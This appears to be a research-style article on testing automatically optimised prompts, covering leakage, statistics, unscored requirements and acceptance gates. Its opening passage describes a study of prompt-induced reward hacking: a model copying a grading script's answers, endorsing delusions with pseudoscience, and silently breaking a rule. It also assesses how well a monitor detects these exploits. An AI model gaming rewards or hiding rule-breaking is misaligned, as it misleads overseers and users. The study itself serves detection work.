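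The monitor was also told which exploit to look for, and the two people who checked its verdicts knew too. The study therefore measures how well a reader can confirm a suspected exploit. Its only evidence on finding an unknown exploit comes from the edits made with a general definition.

Biddulph and Carroll deliberately chose exploits simple enough for a model to carry out without reasoning. A complicated cheat on a programming task usually needs a plan, which tends to appear in the chain of thought. In such cases, they expect prompts to be only about as revealing as chains of thought. They also tested only one task model, which is small by the standards of late 2026.

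Some prompts caused hacking without describing it. One described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", and Qwen then copied the script's answer more often. Another instructed it to use words such as "quantum" and "surveillance", which led it to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. A third required every chain to have exactly three words and no weak links. When Qwen couldn't satisfy both rules, it used a weak link without saying so. Most of these lines were left over after the editor removed the main instruction. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful person would notice that such lines are odd. That seems likely for a prompt of a few hundred characters but less likely for one of 4,000.

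A prompt also doesn't need to mention bad behaviour that the model already shows. In an early version of Word Chain, Qwen rarely criticised its own answers whatever the prompt said, so the optimiser had nothing to add. Someone reading that prompt would have found no sign of the exploit, even though most responses showed it.

Prompts scored lower on the flawed reward than reinforcement learning did in two of the three tasks, so a prompt search may miss an exploit that a retrained model has learned. In Word Chain, showing the optimiser model a retrained model's responses raised the final reward by 0.18, which makes a prompt search useful for describing what another model has learned. It is also a practical first check on a reward, since reinforcement learning needed 20 to 160 times as many responses from the task model.

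Reading a prompt is most likely to reveal an exploit when the exploit contradicts the request and the reader can compare the two. A reader can easily spot "exactly 65 sentences" when the request was for "at least 50", or an instruction to invent missing delivery dates. The fixed passage in Wahi's compliance prompt would have been much harder to catch, because an organisation might well want its explanations to use standard terms. Only a separate measurement of how many faulty clauses the agent found showed that the change had achieved nothing.

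## Deciding whether to accept an optimised prompt

The search produces a new prompt and a score that is probably too high. Five steps help the developer decide whether the new prompt should replace the seed. Before the search, the developer sets aside separate data for feedback, selection and the final test. After the search, the developer runs both prompts on the same test items and counts how many answers the new prompt fixes and how many it breaks. The developer then checks requirements that the score leaves out, such as the output format. Next, the developer tests the new prompt under the conditions of real use, with the same output limit, the same program reading the answers and a realistic mix of inputs. The seed remains a candidate throughout, and the developer keeps it unless the new prompt is clearly better.

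### What 24 examples can show

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) used a search modelled on GEPA to improve a panel of three GPT-5.5 Chat agents that judge whether evidence supports a claim. One search began with the prompt of the "skeptic", the agent that looks for faults, and another began with the domain expert's prompt. The two resulting versions tied on 24 development examples, each getting 16 right, compared with 15 for the original panel. On 120 held-out examples, the skeptic-first version scored 59.17% and the expert-first version 50.83%, compared with 53.33% for the original.

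The usual 95% interval for a share p measured on n examples is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

A score of 16 out of 24 gives a p of 0.667 with a standard error of 0.096, so the margin is about 19 points either way. The interval, 48% to 86%, includes both held-out scores. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 340 examples.

Even with 120 examples, each score has a margin of error of about nine points. The comparison between the two versions is more reliable because both ran on the same examples. The skeptic-first version solved every example the other solved and ten more, a result that two equally good prompts would produce about one time in 500.

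Its lead over the original panel is less certain. It fixed seven answers and broke none, which gives a p-value of 0.016. But Ji had tested seven alternatives, and correcting for that raises the p-value to about 0.11. Running the original panel again also changed its score by about 3.3 points. The best evidence for the gain is a 5.00-point improvement on a second set of 120 examples.

### Choosing the best of many

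Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, estimate how much luck adds to the winning prompt's validation score as

(σ/√n) √(2 ln k).

Here n is the number of validation examples, k is the number of prompts compared, and σ is the standard deviation, across examples, of the difference between the new prompt's score and the seed's. The result is roughly the gain the best of k prompts would show if none were really better than the seed. It is only a guide, because it treats the prompts as independent, whereas each is usually a revision of an earlier one.

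The table applies the formula to four searches with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the task model. The SkillOpt optimiser edits a document of task advice and keeps an edit only if the validation score rises. All gains are in points.

| Search | Validation examples | Prompts compared | Gain expected from luck | Validation gain | Test gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 100 | 9 | 3.8 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
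| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | 20 | 7.9 | 0.8 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 50 | 20 | 8.3 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 100 | 3 | 3.4 | 6.0 | 4.4 |

Only the last search raised the validation score by more than luck would explain, and only that search clearly improved the test score. But a large validation gain doesn't guarantee a better test score. With Qwen3.8-27B as the task model, SkillOpt raised its HotpotQA validation score from 0.620 to 0.776, but the test score fell by 3.2 points. A developer can use the formula to dismiss small gains, but still has to test large ones on new data.

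### Keeping test examples out of the search

A test set loses its value once the optimiser has learned from it. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) measured this effect on prompts for deciding whether a statement counts as hearsay under US court rules. The seed prompt got 44 of 64 test questions right. When they kept those questions out of the search, the optimised prompt got 47 right (73.4%). When they gave the same questions to the optimiser as feedback, it got 61 right (95.3%). They ran each version once, with an early form of their optimiser, but a gap of 14 questions is too large to dismiss as noise. They did not test the second prompt on new questions, where it would probably have done much worse.

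Most leaks are less obvious. If a developer reads the test failures, adds a rule to fix them and runs the test again, they have used the test questions as feedback. In the shop example, two e-mails about the same order might end up in different parts of the data, so a rule learned from one would help with the other. Splitting the data by customer avoids this.

Information from the validation set can also leak into the prompt. In Mitra and Mahmud's main experiments, the optimiser model, GPT-5, was shown which validation answers its last edit had made right or wrong. Over the 17 runs that returned a new prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation data and 5.2 points on the test data. The optimiser's instructions banned copying, and a search of the final prompts for eight-word sequences from the datasets found only stock phrases. A prompt can therefore fit its validation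 examples too closely without copying text from them.

### Counting repaired and broken answers

Suppose the shop's seed prompt handles 70 of 100 e-mails correctly and the new prompt handles 78. The new prompt may have fixed eight answers and broken none, or fixed 20 and broken 12. If the two prompts were equally good, a split at least as uneven as eight to none would occur less than once in 100 times, and one at least as uneven as 20 to 12 about once in five. In the second case, 12 customers whose e-mails the seed prompt handled correctly would also get wrong answers from the new one.

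Net regression is the share of items newly broken minus the share newly repaired. It is −8 points in both cases, so a developer should also report how many items were broken and how many were repaired, as Koh and colleagues did for Contrastive Reflection.

Mitra and Mahmud's results show that average accuracy can hide how many individual answers change. With GPT-4.1 Mini on the hearsay task, optimisation raised validation accuracy from 76% to 96%. On the test set, it repaired seven answers and broke six, so the number of right answers rose from 35 to 36 out of 49. With the same model on a task of removing private details from requests, it repaired ten answers and broke none. In five of the nine combinations of benchmark and model, the number of answers that changed was at least five times the net change.

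A model's answers can vary between runs of the same prompt. Repeating an unchanged prompt on 42 instruction-following tasks changed one result, while an edited prompt in a separate run changed ten. Running the seed prompt twice gives the developer a baseline for this noise.

The test set also has to be larger when the edit changes more results. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of five percentage points, the shop needs about 220 e-mails if the edit changes the result for 7% of them, and about 470 if it changes 15%.

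Mitra and Mahmud also gave the counts to the optimiser. An average of 3.1 training answers changed per round in the five runs with this information, compared with 5.2 in the five runs without it. Test accuracy still fell by more than five points in both cases. The information made the search steadier but didn't produce a better prompt, so the developer still needs to compare the final prompt with the seed.

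### Requirements that the score leaves out

The shop's prompt may ask for JSON with no other text, but the score may depend only on whether the order number and date are right. An optimiser could then raise the score while the outputs break the format rule. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, tested this with GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad. They preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses, measures and statistical tests before the main runs.

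Claude Haiku 4.5 was the task model and Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the prompts. The tasks were HotpotQA, SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage, some of which cannot be answered from it) and IFEval. Each optimiser ran three times on each task, with 100 training examples, 150 validation examples and at most 500 calls to the task model. For the two question-answering tasks, outputs were limited to 200 tokens during both the search and the test.

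On HotpotQA, the seed prompt stated four requirements besides answering correctly:

- return a single JSON object and nothing else
- cite the titles of supporting paragraphs, using only titles in the input
- answer "UNANSWERABLE" if the text does not contain the answer
- keep the answer to 20 words or fewer

The SQuAD prompt had the same requirements except for citations. The optimisers received only the score for exact match with the right answer, while ordinary code checked the other requirements.

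Exact match on HotpotQA rose from 0.193 to 0.536 with GEPA, 0.406 with MIPROv2 and 0.517 with TextGrad. Net regression on citations was 22.3 points with GEPA, 41.6 with MIPROv2 and 10.7 with TextGrad. Two runs of the seed prompt differed by at most 0.7% of items on any requirement, so noise cannot explain these losses. All three optimisers met the preregistered criterion for having damaged requirements that were not part of the score.

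The damage was largely limited to HotpotQA. On SQuAD, exact match rose from 0.350 to between 0.72 and 0.78, and the optimised prompts handled unanswerable questions slightly better than the seed. On IFEval, where the seed already scored 0.908, the searches had almost no effect.

### A shared cause

Han and Kim then noticed that violations of different requirements rose and fell together. This happened because their scoring program counted every content requirement as broken when it couldn't find a JSON object in an output. Of the 1,110 new citation violations, 1,092 came from such outputs.

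All 1,629 unreadable outputs in the question-answering runs were exactly 200 tokens long. The optimised prompts led the model to write out its reasoning before the JSON, so it reached the 200-token limit before giving an answer. Han and Kim reran the HotpotQA prompts with a 1,024-token limit and changed nothing else.

| HotpotQA | Token limit | Seed | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
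| Exact match | 200 | 0.193 | 0.536 | 0.406 | 0.517 |
| Exact match | 1,024 | 0.193 | 0.622 | 0.639 | 0.549 |
| Outputs without readable JSON | 200 | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| Outputs without readable JSON | 1,024 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Net regression in citations (points) | 200 | – | 22.3 | 41.6 | 10.7 |
| Net regression in citations (points) | 1,024 | – | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |
| Net regression in answer length (points) | 200 | – | 26.6 | 46.1 | 13.6 |
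| Net regression in answer length (points) | 1,024 | – | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

With a limit above 200 tokens, the citations became slightly better than the seed prompt's, and MIPROv2 went from the lowest exact match of the three optimisers to the highest. A developer who had compared the optimisers only at 200 tokens would have chosen the wrong one.

The remaining problem was that, at 1,024 tokens, between 26% and 62% of outputs still had reasoning before the JSON, compared with 2.7% for the seed. A program that looks for the first JSON object can handle these outputs, but one that expects only JSON will fail. The seed also broke the JSON-only rule by putting code-formatting marks around the object in 370 of 450 outputs, but a program can easily strip those. The extra reasoning also makes each answer slower and more expensive.

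Reading the prompts would not have exposed the problem, because the key phrase of each requirement was still there in 61 of 63 cases. The model produced reasoning despite an explicit instruction to return only JSON.

Han and Kim did this second analysis after seeing the results, so it was not preregistered. But the failed outputs were exactly as long as the token limit, which is strong evidence for their explanation, and they tested it directly by changing the limit. They tested only one task model, so it is an open question whether others would behave the same way.

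### Why both acceptance gates failed

Han and Kim also tested two gates, automatic rules meant to prevent such damage. To succeed, a gate had to halve the number of new violations without lowering the main score by more than one point. Neither gate met this standard on the question-answering tasks.

After the search, the selection gate took up to three of the best prompts from each run and accepted one only if its net regression was zero or less on every requirement. If none passed, the gate returned the seed prompt. On HotpotQA it rejected all 21 optimised prompts, so exact match went back to 0.187. The gate had detected a real fault at the 200-token limit, but a higher limit would have fixed it and kept the gain in accuracy. On SQuAD the gate kept an optimised prompt in five of nine runs, and average exact match fell from 0.72–0.78 to 0.50–0.61.

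The rule was also too strict given the noise. In three HotpotQA runs, the seed prompt failed when the program retested it, because one or two answers had changed by chance. Having several requirements makes this worse. If a harmless prompt has a 30% chance of showing a small loss on each requirement, and the four requirements are independent, it passes all of them only 24% of the time.

During the search, the second gate gave a score of zero to any output that broke a requirement, and the optimiser model received a description of the violation. With GEPA, the share of outputs that were pure JSON rose from 19% to 74%, but exact match fell from 0.536 to 0.474. With TextGrad, the share rose from 64% to 78%, and exact match fell from 0.517 to 0.377. Both sets of prompts also scored lower than the ungated ones at 1,024 tokens, so a shortage of tokens does not fully explain the loss.

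MIPROv2 returned the seed in all six of its gated runs on these tasks. Formatting marks in more than 90% of the seed's outputs broke the JSON rule, so the seed scored about 5% on HotpotQA and 0% on SQuAD. Han and Kim did not establish why MIPROv2 adopted none of its other candidates, but a rule that gives nearly every output zero provides little information for comparing prompts.

A developer who wants a gate should therefore run the seed prompt through it first. If the seed fails because of something harmless, such as formatting marks, the program that reads the output can remove them before the check. The gate also needs a tolerance at least as large as the difference between two runs of the seed. When a prompt fails several checks at once, it is worth looking for a common cause before discarding it. Han and Kim's gates were simple by design, so their failure does not show that optimisers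 built to handle several goals would also fail.

### The settings of real use

Output limits and parsers are easy to copy from the live system, but the mix of inputs is harder to reproduce, and a different mix can reverse a decision. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well language models detect false references in scientific papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 47.6% of the false references and wrongly flagged 5.0% of the genuine ones. On the benchmark, where 54% of entries are false, about 92% of its flags are correct. If only 2% were false, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for submitted papers, about 16% of its flags would be correct.

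Suppose an optimiser finds a prompt that flags 10 percentage points more of the false references but also 5 points more of the genuine ones. Accuracy rises by 3.1 points on the benchmark but falls by 4.7 points at the realistic rate of false references. Changes like this are plausible, since wording alone moved a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 points in a small test by Kim and colleagues. The developer should recalculate the score for the expected mix of false and genuine references before accepting the prompt.

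This stage should include the source-and-target comparison if the inputs will come from a new population, and paraphrase tests if people will edit the prompt.

### When the seed prompt is defective

Keeping the seed as a candidate is a safeguard only if the seed works. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA on GSM8K's maths problems, starting from what they identify as GEPA's official seed prompt. That prompt required JSON with the field "final_answer" before the field "solution_pad", so the model had to give its answer before any working. GEPA lowered accuracy from 23.81% to 13.50%, whereas a well-formed seed scores about 85%.

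GEPA's optimiser model repeatedly proposed step-by-step instructions, more careful arithmetic and clearer formatting, but left the fields in the same order. With Qwen3-4B as the task model, neither Qwen3-8B nor GPT-4o-mini as the optimiser ever identified the field order as the cause.

Liu and colleagues repaired the prompt with their own optimiser, VISTA, which separates diagnosis from rewriting:

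1. One agent proposes several possible causes, guided by a list of common faults that the researchers compiled.
2. Another agent rewrites the prompt once for each cause.
3. The program tests every rewrite on a small batch and takes the one that gains most.
4. If it also holds up on validation data, the program adds it to the pool with a label for the cause.

VISTA also occasionally restarts from a blank prompt, which frees it from the seed's faults. From the same seed, it reached 87.57%. The list of faults may explain much of this success, but it can only help with faults that somebody thought to include. A person who knew that models need to reason before they answer could have quickly swapped the two fields by hand.

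Optimisers can improve more easily on other bad seed prompts. In *ESPO* (2026), GEPA started from deliberately weak prompts on seven datasets and raised average accuracy from 31.1% to 70.9%. The paper's own optimiser reached 74.7%. One likely reason these seeds are easier to fix is that an optimiser model can recognise that an instruction is misleading, whereas the order of two JSON fields looks like a harmless detail.

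GEPA keeps the seed prompt in its pool of candidates, but in Liu and colleagues' experiment it still returned a prompt that was worse than the seed. The developer therefore has to compare the two on the final test set, even if the optimiser has already compared them on validation data.

### When the model already does well

A strong seed prompt leaves little room for improvement. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) tested five unnamed models from 2024. On OpenbookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Model A scored 97.40% with a plain instruction and five worked examples. After MIPRO rewrote the instruction and chose new examples, accuracy fell to 85.40%. On the 500 test questions, the new prompt could have added at most 13 correct answers, but it produced 60 fewer.

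The new instruction described a high-stakes quiz competition and added a clause telling the model to begin with a fixed phrase about reasoning step by step, then give its answer as a letter. In the printed example, the model reasons correctly and names the right option but leaves out the line with the letter, so the scoring program marks the answer wrong. Sadjoli and colleagues think the added clause confused the model, but they didn't test the prompt without it.

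The other four models changed by less than two points on the same task, so such a drop is not typical. When Model A's prompt had no worked examples, TextGrad's instruction raised its score from 66.40% to 96.80%. Whether a search is worthwhile depends on how much the current prompt can be improved, and adding a few worked examples may achieve most of that improvement without one.

*The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes a similar pattern on AIME's competition maths problems, where the starting prompt was already close to the best available and extra rules consistently lowered validation scores. On most tasks, Mitra and Mahmud's optimiser skips the search if the starting prompt gets at least 95% of the training questions right. A developer with a prompt that good would probably do better to look at the remaining failures by hand.

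### A checklist

1. Read the seed and fix its structure before searching. GEPA lowered accuracy from 23.81% to 13.50% because nobody had moved the answer field after the working.
2. Consider skipping the search if the seed is already near the top of the scale. Model A went from 97.40% to 85.40%.
3. Keep the final test examples away from the optimiser and from anyone editing the prompt. Using them as feedback turned 73.4% into 95.3%.
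4. Test on hundreds of examples. Two prompts that tied at 16 of 24 were 8.34 points apart on 120.
5. Be more sceptical of a validation gain the more prompts the search compared. SkillOpt's best of 20 gained 6.0 points on validation data and 0.4 on the test.
6. Count repaired and broken answers. One hearsay prompt changed 13 answers for a net gain of one.
7. Check the unscored requirements, then look for a shared cause. Missing JSON accounted for 1,092 of 1,110 new citation violations.
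8. Use the live system's output limit and parser. Raising the limit from 200 to 1,024 tokens moved MIPROv2 from last place to first.
9. Give any automatic gate a tolerance for noise. In three of Han and Kim's runs, the seed failed a comparison with itself.
10. Return to the seed if the new prompt doesn't beat it on the final test. SkillOpt's prompt for Qwen3.8-27B gained 15.6 points on validation data and then lost 3.2 on the test.
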